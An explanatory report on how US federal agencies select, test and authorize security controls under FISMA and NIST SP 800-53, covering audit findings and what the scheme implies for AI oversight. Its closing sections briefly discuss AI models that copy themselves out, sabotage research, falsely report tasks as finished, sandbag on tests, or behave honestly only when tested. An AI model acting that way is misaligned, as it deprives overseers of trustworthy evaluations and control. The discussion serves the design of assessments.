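# FISMA and NIST SP 800-53 as a model and a warning for AI oversight

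## How federal agencies choose, test and approve security controls

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) requires every US federal agency to run a program for protecting its information and computer systems. Agencies comply largely by choosing safeguards, called controls, from Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53), a catalog that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. A control can be as simple as removing the accounts of departed staff within a set number of days. Independent auditors evaluate each agency's program every year.

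People who design oversight for artificial intelligence look at FISMA as a precedent for turning technical standards into duties. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) called the federal government's practice of writing NIST's security standards into its purchasing contracts a blueprint for AI, and noted that members of Congress and industry leaders had drawn the same comparison. Critics see FISMA as a warning because an agency can formally meet every listed requirement without reducing the underlying risk, a failure known as checklist compliance.

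### The two statutes and the division of roles

The 2002 act required each agency to develop, document and implement a security program for all the information and systems that support its operations, including those run by contractors. It required NIST to sort systems by level of risk and write minimum requirements for each level. Only the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had authority to oversee the civilian agencies. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2014) reported in *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014* that OMB had the equivalent of two or three full-time employees managing this work for the entire government. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had more than 400 people working on the security of government networks. OMB had therefore handed most of its oversight work to DHS by memorandum in 2010, though no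 statute authorized the transfer. In 2013 the two gave agencies conflicting instructions on annual reporting.

Congress wrote the arrangement into law in the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014*, which largely replaced the earlier act and kept its acronym, FISMA. The new act left policy with OMB and made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for administering it. The Secretary can issue binding operational directives, which require agencies to address a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. OMB can revise or repeal a directive that departs from its policies, and the Secretary must ensure that no directive conflicts with NIST's standards. These DHS powers do not cover national security systems.

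The 2014 act also changed what agencies report. It required OMB to define a "major incident", and an agency must now notify Congress within seven days of having reasonable grounds to conclude that one has occurred. The act was also meant to reduce routine paperwork. The Senate committee wrote that agencies had been required to produce "large binders of paperwork every three years" to show that their controls were in place, a practice that critics thought did little for security. The committee wanted automated, continuous monitoring instead.

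The Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) describes how the work is divided under FISMA. OMB makes policy and reports to Congress each year. NIST writes the standards and guidelines. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, issues binding directives and works with OMB on the measures that agencies' chief information officers must report. Each agency's inspector general (IG), an independent auditor within the agency, evaluates its security program every year. An agency without an IG hires an outside auditor. GAO audits the executive branch for Congress and reports periodically on how well the system is working.

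### From an impact rating to a list of controls

NIST divides the agency's own work into seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Preparation mostly means naming the responsible officials, listing the systems and working out which controls the agency can provide once for all of them. To illustrate the other steps, suppose an agency runs a system that takes applications for a monthly benefit, stores applicants' income records and calculates each person's payment.

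Categorization follows Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199. The agency asks how much harm would result if the system lost confidentiality (outsiders read the records), integrity (somebody alters them) or availability (the system goes down). A limited adverse effect counts as low, a serious one as moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one as high. Leaked income records would do applicants serious harm, and altered ones would send money to the wrong people. A day's outage would be a nuisance, since payments go out once a month. In the standard's notation, the security category (SC) of the system is:

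SC = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

A second standard, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the highest of its three ratings, which here is moderate. It also sets minimum requirements in 17 areas, such as access control and contingency planning. Each area gets only a few broad sentences, and FIPS 200 refers agencies to SP 800-53 for the detail. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, lists a baseline, or starting set of controls, for each rating. The low baseline has 149 controls, the moderate 287 and the high 370. These totals count each "enhancement", an addition that strengthens a basic control, as a separate control.

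Schoemaker defends this grading, arguing that managing every risk with the same care wastes effort on small systems and leaves too little for large ones. But the rating depends heavily on whether an office calls the potential harm "limited" or "serious", and FIPS 199 attaches no numbers to either word. Moving from low to moderate means 138 more controls for the benefits office, so an office short of money has a reason to find the harm limited. Offices that lack time can also copy the rating of a similar system without considering what a breach of their own would do.

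The full catalog is much larger than any of the baselines drawn from it. SaltyCloud's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, a vendor's guide, counts 1,196 controls in 20 families as of 2026. Each family has a two-letter code, and each control has a number, a statement of what the organization must do, a discussion, a list of related controls and, often, enhancements. Many statements contain blanks for the agency to fill in. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) distinguishes controls that concern functionality, meaning what a safeguard does, from those that concern assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that it works.

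The benefits office can tailor its 287 controls. It removes those that cannot apply (wireless controls, if the system has no wireless network), replaces those that are impractical, adds controls for unusual risks and fills in the blanks in the controls' text. Tailoring also corrects a side effect of the highest-rating rule. The office rated availability low, yet the moderate baseline requires an alternate processing site, ready to take over if the main one fails. SP 800-53B lets an agency use the low baseline for controls that serve only availability, if its risk assessment supports the change. The low baseline does not require an alternate site, so the office drops the control and records why. For some kinds of system, an agency can start from an overlay, a published set of such adjustments. NIST has issued one for industrial control systems and has taken up the idea for AI.

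The office inherits other controls. The agency's data center supplies the guards, locks and backup power for every system in the building, so each system's plan doesn't need to document them again. Inheritance saves a lot of work, but safeguards can easily be missed. If the data center patches the operating systems and the benefits team patches its own application, the database in between may go unpatched unless someone is responsible for it. The office can quickly write "inherited from the data center" in a plan, but this is true only if the data center agrees and has had its own controls tested recently.

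### One control from its text to the assessor's test

Control SI-2, flaw remediation, is the second control in the System and Information Integrity family, and it appears in all three baselines. It has four parts. The agency must:

- identify, report and correct flaws in the system;
- test updates for effectiveness and side effects before installing them;
- install security-relevant updates within a period, counted from their release, that the agency itself defines;
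- make the fixing of flaws part of configuration management, the process through which it approves and records changes.

At the moderate level, an enhancement called SI-2(2) adds an automated check for missing updates. It has two more blanks, one for the tool and one for how often the check runs. The benefits office fills in the three blanks with "30 days", "a vulnerability scanner" and "once a week".

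Most of the protection depends on how agencies fill in those blanks. The office would have satisfied the same sentence of the catalog if it had written 180 days. The 2014 act gives DHS a way to limit that freedom, and CISA (2026) used it on June 10, 2026, when it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The deadline for fixing a flaw now depends on whether the affected machine is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers are already known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control a successful attack gives them. When all four factors point to high risk, the limit is three days, according to Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. CISA issued the directive partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack on those who have not installed it.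 Agencies must start following the new deadlines by December 7, 2026, and FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that authorizes cloud services, reminds its suppliers that the limits are maximums. CISA's deadlines are still weaker than they sound. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* points out that the 2021 directive on exploited flaws required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize late ones.

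NIST has revised this control too. As of July 24, 2026, the latest version of the catalog was Release 5.2.0, published on August 27, 2025. *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page that NIST still updates, shows that the institute released a draft on July 22, 2025, took comments for two weeks and finished in just over a month. The release revised the discussion of SI-2 and added an enhancement, SI-2(7), on finding the root cause of a flaw. It did not change the baselines, so the benefits office can choose whether to use SI-2(7). This is typical of how the catalog grows. NIST can add a control quickly, but requiring anyone to use it takes a separate decision.

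Next the office puts the control into practice and describes it in the system's security plan. A useful description names the scanner, the team that reads its results and the meeting where changes are approved. An office that only restates the control in the present tense ("the agency identifies, reports and corrects system flaws") completes the entry but gives an assessor nothing to check.

SP 800-53A, the assessor's manual, breaks each control into separate statements for the assessor to confirm and offers three methods: examine documents and records, interview staff, and test the mechanism itself. For SI-2, the assessor has to confirm that the agency has defined an installation period, and that it identifies, reports and corrects flaws, tests updates before installing them, and installs them on time. Suppose the assessor reads the patching policy and the change records, talks to the administrators,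 then scans 40 servers and compares the dates. Thirty-six are in order, but four lack a database update that came out 75 days earlier. The administrators explain that they held the update back because it broke the payment calculation in a trial run. By following SI-2's requirement to test updates first, they missed the installation deadline, so the assessor records a finding of "other than satisfied".

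An assessor who had examined only documents would have found a policy that said "30 days" and checked nothing further. The manual largely leaves the people planning an assessment to decide which methods to use and how thoroughly to apply them, so two reports with identical conclusions can rest on very different amounts of checking. Agencies' own figures for fiscal year 2022, which GAO compiled for 23 large civilian agencies, suggest that the more thorough kinds of test were rare. Red teams, which imitate real attackers, had tested 318 of 6,218 systems, or 5 percent. The baselines did not require more. Even ordinary penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, is required only at the high level.

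### Accepting the remaining risk

The four servers now go into the plan of action and milestones, the list of weaknesses that the agency has found and not yet fixed. An entry for them might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | SI-2: four database servers lack a security update 75 days after its release (limit: 30 days) |
| Source | Assessor's scan |
| Owner | Head of the benefits application team |
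| Resources | Two developers for six weeks |
| Interim protection | Firewall rule that admits only three internal machines |
| Milestones | Repair payment module by week 6; retest update by week 8; install by week 10 |
| Status | Open |

The security plan, the assessment report and this list go to the authorizing official, a senior manager who decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. If so, the official signs an authorization to operate. OMB's Circular A-130 requires agencies to authorize a system before it runs and periodically afterwards, as NIST's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) Background* explains. In the example, the official signs on condition that the team keeps to its ten weeks, because the servers are not on the public internet, no one is known to be exploiting the flaw, and the payments have to go out. Another official might have refused,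 and SP 800-53 provides no way to determine which decision was right.

Authorization is the best feature of the procedure because it makes a named official responsible for the risk. It is also the step that can most easily become a formality. The official reads a long package written by people who want approval, often with a launch date approaching, and a refusal stops a service the public depends on. GAO reports that the 23 agencies had authorized 5,959 of their 6,218 systems in fiscal year 2022. The other 259 were operating without authorization. Eleven agencies had authorized all their systems, and one had authorized only 54 percent. These figures don't show how many packages officials sent back or how much risk they accepted with each signature.

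Monitoring then keeps the decision up to date. The scanner runs weekly, the team updates its entry, and the office repeats assessment and authorization after a major change to the system. Once a year the chief information officer reports to the head of the agency on the program, including progress on the unfixed weaknesses. Every quarter the agency also answers hundreds of data requests for OMB's metrics, such as how many systems have an authorization or use encryption. If staff spend their time on these requests instead of on the servers, much of the paperwork that Congress hoped to remove in 2014 can return in electronic form.

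NIST says that its standards are not a "FISMA Compliance checklist" and that compliance is a byproduct of a sound, risk-based program. This fairly describes the design. An agency has to make real decisions about harm, which controls to drop, how long a deadline to set and what to leave unfixed before it can get from FIPS 199 to a signed authorization. But an overseer with thousands of systems to watch can count authorizations and overdue entries far more easily than it can judge those decisions. The benefits office now has an overdue patch on its record because its assessor ran a scan, while a neighboring office with the same four servers has none because its assessor only read the policy document.

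## What the audits found and what they can prove

The 2002 act required IGs to assess whether their agencies had complied with the law and its standards. Since 2014, IGs have also had to judge whether their agencies' security programs are effective. Effectiveness is harder to judge because the evidence consists of thousands of small facts, like the benefits office's late patch, and an auditor sees only some of them.

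### From 25 metrics to one verdict

Until 2015, IGs mostly answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agency had given its staff security training. The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report* (2024), by CIGIE, the council of federal IGs, says such answers made it difficult to judge effectiveness consistently. CIGIE and OMB replaced the questions with a five-level maturity scale. The right-hand column below applies the scale to patching, with invented examples.

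| Level | Meaning | Patching at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | No formal policy | Administrators install updates when someone complains |
| 2. Defined | A written policy that staff follow unevenly | A 30-day rule exists, and many teams miss it |
| 3. Consistently implemented | Staff follow the policy, but the agency lacks measures of its effect | Teams patch on time, and nobody tracks how long flaws stay open |
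| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency measures results everywhere and acts on them | Managers compare patching times across bureaus and step in where they are slow |
| 5. Optimized | The practice is routine and adapts to new threats | The agency shortens its deadlines when attackers start using a flaw |

OMB treats level 4 as effective. An agency that patches every server on time but keeps no figures on its patching stays at level 3. The scale therefore measures how well an agency manages its security, and only indirectly how hard its systems are to break into.

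IGs score 20 core metrics every year, including one on fixing flaws. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) added five supplemental metrics on governance, data inventories and equipment monitoring. The 25 metrics are grouped into ten domains, such as incident response and supply chain risk, and the domains into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The IG averages the scores at each level and then decides whether the whole program is effective.

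The choice of average can change a domain's rating considerably. Before 2023, a domain received the level that occurred most often among its metrics. In CIGIE's example, a domain with three metrics at level 2 and four at level 4 was rated level 4, although the mean of those seven scores is 3.14.

An IG can also call a program effective below level 4 if the agency's mission, resources and risks justify it. In fiscal year 2022, the Environmental Protection Agency's IG gave the agency level 3 in all five functions then in use and rated its program effective. The Interior Department's IG gave that department level 4 in two functions and level 3 in the other three, but rated its program ineffective. (The EPA later met the normal standard, with level 4 on 30 of 37 metrics in its IG's fiscal year 2024 evaluation.) GAO told OMB in March 2022 that this discretion made ratings hard to compare and asked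 for a more precise overall scale than "effective" or "not effective". OMB refused, arguing that the existing scale was precise enough and left room for context.

### Eight of 23

GAO's January 2024 study compiled inspectors general's (IGs') ratings of information security programs at 23 large civilian agencies, leaving out the Defense Department, which classifies its results. GAO analyzed the agencies' and IGs' reports for fiscal years 2021 and 2022, sent questionnaires to both groups and interviewed officials at five of the higher-scoring agencies. IGs rated five of the 23 programs effective in 2021 and eight in 2022, when Homeland Security, Education and Justice joined the list. No more than eight programs were rated effective in any year from 2017 to 2022.

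The rise from five to eight is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because IGs scored agencies on 57 metrics in 2021 and on only the 20 core ones in 2022. CIGIE found that effectiveness ratings rose by 12 percent among large agencies in 2022 and fell by 9 percent among small ones, and it linked both changes to the new set of metrics.

CIGIE's own total, which covered 84 to 86 agencies a year, is more favorable. It found that about 60 percent had effective programs throughout fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Most of them are small, and small agencies did much better than large ones. CIGIE suspects that large departments struggle to apply one program across many bureaus. Across the government, IGs gave their highest marks for incident response and security training, and some of their lowest for supply chain risk, configuration settings and fixing flaws.

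GAO also asked the IGs of 24 agencies, this time including Defense, why programs failed. Twenty-one named poor management accountability as at least part of the cause, 19 named a shortage of resources, 14 named staffing and 12 named unclear responsibilities. But only seven IGs called accountability a significant factor, and no more than four said the same of any other cause. When GAO reviewed the audit reports themselves, the most common causes were gaps in the agencies' own standards and in quality control, meaning that nobody had checked whether staff met the requirements.

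Results for later years vary by agency, and these few examples cannot establish a government-wide rate. USAID OIG's *FISMA* rated USAID's program effective through April 14, 2025. Health and Human Services failed in all five functions in an audit from late 2024, according to Fox's *OIG again deems HHS' infosec program ineffective*. The Small Business Administration, one of the five agencies whose good practices GAO had studied, fell below the standard in nine of ten domains for fiscal year 2025 but earned the top level for incident response, FedScoop reported.

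The Department of Veterans Affairs shows how findings repeat. VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2024* made 23 recommendations. A year later, auditors examined 24 applications and support systems at 11 facilities and in the department's cloud. They closed six of the old recommendations, carried over the other 17 and added two, according to *VA FISMA Audit Flags Security Gaps, Issues 19 Recommendations* (Jamison, 2026). The weaknesses included late patches, outdated systems and poor access controls. The department did not concur with the recommendations, and FISMA gives the inspector general no means of making it act on them.

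### Metrics and incident counts

An agency can score well on a security metric while leaving most of its machines unprotected. One agency's technology office gave GAO an example using the metric for encryption of stored data, which counts systems rather than machines. Suppose an agency has ten systems. Nine are single servers that encrypt their data, and the tenth consists of 100,000 devices that hold sensitive data without encryption. The agency can correctly report that 90 percent of its systems encrypt stored data, although only 9 of its 100,009 machines do, or about 0.009 percent.

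Counting devices would fix this case but fail in others, because one database server can hold more records than thousands of laptops. The official figure for fiscal year 2022, that agencies encrypted stored data on 79 percent of their systems, has the same defect, so the actual gap could be small or very large. Half of the 24 technology offices, and 10 of the 23 IGs who answered, told GAO that the metrics do not always measure effectiveness accurately. GAO recommended that OMB tie the metrics to performance goals, risk and the causes of failure. In February 2025, GAO still listed both of its recommendations as open.

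Incident counts are an unreliable measure of security because an agency can report only what it notices. Better detection raises the count, and undetected intrusions are left out. Civilian agencies reported 35,277 incidents in fiscal year 2017 and 30,659 in 2022, a fall of 13 percent, but that doesn't establish that they became more secure. Officials have reported progress both when counts fell and when they rose. In its report for 2019, OMB connected a fall in incidents with maturing security programs, though it warned that the threat had not diminished, according to Security Magazine. When incidents rose to 32,211 in 2023, the annual report also described improved detection, according to Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024).

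Even the size of that rise is uncertain. Government Executive gives 29,319 incidents for 2022, which makes the increase almost 10 percent, while GAO's figure for that year makes it 5 percent. The totals also count a stolen laptop and the theft of a national database as one incident each, and the largest category in 2022 was "other/unknown".

### The breach at the Office of Personnel Management

At the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, the IG had reported serious security weaknesses since fiscal year 2007. In November 2014, *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorization that year were running without a valid authorization. OPM had no complete inventory of its servers and databases, and none of its 47 major applications required staff to log in with a smart card. The IG advised OPM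 to consider shutting down the unauthorized systems, but OPM kept them running.

In June 2015 OPM disclosed that intruders had taken the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees. It then found that they had also taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. *The OPM Data Breach* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2016) established that the intruders copied the background files in July and August 2014. The November audit therefore came too late to prevent the theft, though earlier audits might have prevented it. The intruders used a contractor's stolen login, and the committee concluded that basic controls, which the rules already required, could have delayed or even prevented the theft.

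OPM's director resigned in July 2015. By then, OMB had ordered a 30-day "sprint" in which civilian agencies raised the share of users with strong authentication from 42 to 72 percent. Agencies could evidently meet this old requirement quickly once the White House was monitoring them. The effect was less lasting on OPM's wider program, which its IG still rated ineffective in fiscal years 2021 and 2022.

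### Did compliance fail, or did agencies fail to comply?

Some conclude from this record that compliance does not produce security, because agencies spend their effort on documents and metrics that don't hinder attackers. Fifteen of the 24 technology offices told GAO that the metrics should focus more on risk and less on compliance, and nine IGs agreed. Others answer that agencies never complied, so nobody knows what compliance would have achieved. OPM fits this second view well, because it lacked controls that the rules had long required, and its auditors had pointed this out.

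A decade after writing the 2014 act, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs noted in *Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2023* (2024) that agencies were still getting poor marks, and it proposed revising the law again. A revision makes sense if the requirements are at fault, but if agencies are ignoring sound requirements, new ones will do little unless someone can enforce them.

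A direct test would be whether agencies with high scores suffer fewer successful attacks. CIGIE ran a regression on the scores for 2020 to 2022, but it used the IG's overall verdict as the outcome. For each additional level in the protect function, a program was 3.32 times more likely to be rated "effective." The IGs assign both the scores and the verdict, so this shows only which scores influence their verdict.

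GAO's study allows a rough comparison of IG ratings with actual breaches. It describes three major incidents in fiscal year 2022 and three noteworthy ones in 2023, which together affected seven of the 23 agencies. IGs had rated two of the seven effective for 2022: Education, where a flaw in a contractor's loan website exposed personal data, and Justice, where ransomware hit the US Marshals. The other five were Agriculture, Treasury, Energy, State and Commerce. The incidents therefore affected two of the eight agencies rated effective (25 percent) and five of the 15 rated ineffective (33 percent). A breach at one more effective agency would have reversed the order. The comparison also doesn't account for some departments being more attractive to foreign spies than others.

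One of these incidents shows how much a single score can leave out. In June 2023 hackers based in China exploited a weakness in Microsoft's cloud to read email at the State and Commerce departments. Both had received level 2 for detection the year before. Yet State's own analysts discovered the intrusion (Cyber Safety Review Board, 2024, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*). State had paid for more detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Because the weakness was Microsoft's, a perfect score at either department would probably not have kept the hackers out.

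Simulated attacks would distinguish between the two readings better than real ones, because every agency could face the same attacker. An outside team could attack a random sample of systems with the same tools and time limit, then compare its success against each system with how complete the paperwork was beforehand and how many controls had already passed a technical test. If systems with more passing controls held out longer but better paperwork made no difference, the fault would lie mainly in how agencies comply and how auditors check. If passing controls made no difference either, the catalog itself would be in doubt. Agencies have few such results because red-team exercises are rare and only 20 percent of the systems in GAO's study had undergone automated testing of whether their controls worked.

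### The State Department's answer to paperwork

Complaints about FISMA's paperwork began soon after the law passed. John Streufert, then the State Department's chief information security officer, told Congress in 2010 that the department had spent $133 million over six years certifying about 150 major systems. The work had produced 95,000 pages, at about $1,400 a page. Many described systems that had changed since the assessor's visit.

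Streufert's alternative was iPost, a program that scanned the department's Windows computers every few days and gave each one risk points for missing patches, weak settings and other faults. iPost averaged the points for each embassy or office and turned the average into a letter grade, so that a local administrator could see which repair would improve the grade most. Between July 2008 and July 2009 the department's average risk score fell by almost 90 percent.

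GAO's *Information Security: State Has Taken Steps to Implement a Continuous Monitoring Application, but Key Challenges Remain* (2011) found that the program had helped the department see and fix problems. But iPost covered only Windows machines, not equipment such as routers, and the department had not shown that the points reflected the threats it faced or the harm a breach would do. The fall in points therefore shows that administrators fixed many known vulnerabilities, but it may overstate how much safer the department became. In November 2014 the department had to shut down its unclassified email to remove intruders.

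DHS extended the approach to the whole government in 2012 through Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a program whose sensors feed a dashboard at each agency and a federal one at CISA. Its estimated cost through 2031 is about $10 billion. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) credits the program with meeting two of its four goals, reducing exposure to known flaws and improving the response to incidents. That judgment is based partly on a survey in which 22 of 23 agencies said the program helped reduce their exposure. The other two goals were a clearer view of security across the government and less reporting work. Twenty-one agencies had not fully installed the tools for network security and data protection. Four found that the program helped automate FISMA reporting, but seven had data so unreliable that staff were correcting it by hand.

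### What auditors cannot compel

Better measurement does not help if nobody has to act on it. In December 2024 CISA issued a binding directive requiring agencies to adopt secure settings for their cloud software by June 2025. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports the DHS inspector general's finding that 88 of 102 civilian agencies (86 percent) missed the deadline. In February 2026, 78 of the 102 (76 percent) still did not comply. These figures may exaggerate the danger, because an agency that lacked one required setting counted the same as one that lacked them all. But the missing settings included multifactor authentication, the kind of protection that OPM had lacked in 2014. The inspector general concluded that CISA has no authority to make agencies carry out its directives fully and on time.

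The auditors' position has become less secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 IGs, including those at Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services and the Small Business Administration. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight IGs who had sued.

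Even after the dismissals, the inspector general (IG) offices at Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration published critical audits for fiscal year 2025. Pressure on an IG would be harder to detect in the overall verdict, because the scoring rules let an IG rate a level 3 program effective. A reader of the audit would have trouble telling whether the IG used that discretion fairly or out of fear.

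## Writing requirements for AI systems

Federal auditors can at least check the facts against a written rule, as the benefits office's assessor did with the overdue update. NIST's main guidance on AI risk allows few such checks.

### The AI RMF beside a security control

In 2020 Congress directed NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. The resulting *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), published in 2023, divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" identifies a system's context and risks, "measure" assesses those risks, and "manage" addresses them. The functions are divided into 72 subcategories, each a sentence describing something a well-run organization has in place.

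The framework is voluntary and meant for organizations of every size and sector. It has no baselines, so a small firm that uses a résumé filter and a company that trains the most capable models start from the same 72 subcategories. NIST also does not specify how many subcategories an organization must meet to pass, or how well it must meet them.

The table compares one subcategory, in paraphrase, with a control from SP 800-53.

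| | SP 800-53, control AC-3(2) | AI RMF, subcategory MANAGE 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Two authorized people must approve every command on a list that the organization draws up | The organization can override or switch off an AI system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and staff know who is responsible |
| What an auditor can test | Log in as one person, try a listed command and see whether it runs | Find the off switch and ask the responsible staff to use it in a drill |
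| What an auditor cannot settle | Whether the list includes every dangerous command | How bad the results must be before staff have to use the switch |

AC-3(2) is a prescriptive requirement, which names the safeguard, while MANAGE 2.4 is an outcome-based one, which describes a result and leaves the means to the organization. Both leave room for judgment. Under AC-3(2), an organization could list only trivial commands, but an auditor can read the list and object to what is missing. The phrase "inconsistent with intended use" in MANAGE 2.4 is much harder to enforce, because the organization itself decides what use it intended.

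Outcome-based wording lasts longer when technology changes quickly. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) argues that a focus on outcomes, if applied well, should also help organizations avoid checklist compliance. The subcategory MAP 1.5 gives reason to doubt this. It calls for an organization to determine and document its risk tolerances, and a reckless company could do so by documenting a very high tolerance.

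Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing minimum for developers of large models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They chose nine high-priority steps, including adversarial testing, a review of all the steps before each major decision to go ahead, and thresholds for unacceptable risk, which developers still set themselves. Supervisors of a single industry can be more specific. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, with illustrative controls and risk tiers (OCC, 2026).

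NIST is revising the AI RMF but had not released a new version by early December 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One category, GOVERN 3, concerns diversity and inclusion in the workforce, so the revision will have to change more than a few phrases. These deletions would not make the remaining subcategories easier to audit.

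### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST has also begun adapting SP 800-53 to AI through overlays. The project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was called *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* until October 20, 2026. An executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST did not change its earlier documents, and the project still has the same five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers. The overlays are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that agencies already rate under FIPS 199.

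By December 2026, NIST had not published even a draft overlay. It issued a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. It planned to release the first draft by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources.

The outline, NIST (2026), uses as examples a model that predicts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants. NIST assumes the organization already has the moderate baseline in place. The outline matches known attacks on machine learning to controls in the catalog and adapts each control to the use case. Six of the 11 sample controls are outside the moderate baseline, so the overlay would add to what an ordinary system needs.

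NIST did not change the requirement in any of the 11 controls. It added explanations to all of them but proposed a value for a blank in only one, on how often to scan for vulnerabilities. Part of that value, "at organization-defined intervals", still leaves the frequency to the organization. The explanations are more useful. For the control on least privilege, which limits users to the access they need, NIST suggests that training pipelines and monitoring agents should each have their own identity, with access only to specific data and models.

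These controls would help against an attacker who corrupts the hiring model's training data. They would do much less about a model that ranks applicants badly without an attacker's interference, although NIST mentions bias as a possible effect of a configuration change. The planned overlay for developers would come closer to addressing safety. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would connect SP 800-53 to draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, "resources pending".

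Attacks on AI systems are changing while NIST writes its requirements. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft catalog of attacks that focuses on AI agents. The January outline relied on the catalog's 2025 edition, so NIST may have to redo some of the outline's matches between attacks and controls.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from leading AI companies, has drafted a more detailed overlay. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is for developers who want to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The main target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the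 model.

Thiergart and colleagues keep NIST's controls word for word but change how developers apply them by filling in blanks and adding guidance. For AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve certain actions, they emphasize operations on the model weights and on the encryption keys that protect them. One of the two people who approve a weight operation must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. NIST's baselines do not require AC-3(2), even for high-impact systems.

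They also add building rules that have no equivalent in SP 800-53, taken from the standards for US intelligence facilities. Rooms must have shielding against radio emissions and, where safety codes allow, no windows. The weights are kept in an isolated part of the network, and a physical limit on outgoing traffic makes them slow to steal. At one megabit per second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about six months. An assessor can measure this limit without relying on the developer's documents.

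Other requirements are harder to meet. Developers must screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate their models, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current method reliably detects such content when the attacker is sophisticated. They also warn that the traffic limit may make training one model across several sites infeasible. They count a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat, but this version has no measures specifically for it.

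### Two requirements tested

Ee and colleagues proposed a catalog of controls for the most capable models that would cover safety as well as security. They hoped that NIST, or else an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, would write it. The format of SP 800-53 suits some requirements in such a catalog better than others.

The requirement "Only named staff can copy the model weights" suits the SP 800-53 approach well. A developer can make it precise by listing the staff and every place that holds the weights, including backups. An assessor can try to copy a file from an account that is not on the list, then compare the transfer log with the list. A red team can look for routes that the developer forgot. The safeguard should still work after the model changes, since the new weights are kept in the same storage. The storage server will also refuse an unauthorized request whether it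 comes from an assessor or a thief. Staff may behave better when they expect an audit, which is a reason for surprise tests. The safeguard becomes less certain if the developer lets the model help run the storage system, because the safeguard then depends partly on how the model behaves.

A requirement that a model not deceive its users is hard to state precisely. The model may give a false answer by mistake, or mislead with a true answer that leaves something out. A user may also have asked it to bluff in a card game. A developer could adopt a narrower rule, such as that the model must not report a task as finished when its records show otherwise. An assessor can check that rule, but it leaves out most of what people mean by deception.

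If an assessor runs 3,000 tasks and finds no false reports, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 0.1 percent. At just under that rate, a service that handles ten million tasks a day would produce almost 10,000 false reports daily. The 95 percent figure also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use.

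A change to the model can make the result out of date. NIST warns in its January outline that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behavior. Retraining can do the same to any model, so the assessor would need to repeat the test for each version. A model that recognizes tests is a harder problem. Barrett and colleagues list among their risks situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests for dangerous abilities. A model that can distinguish tests from real use might report honestly only during tests, and 30,000 more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

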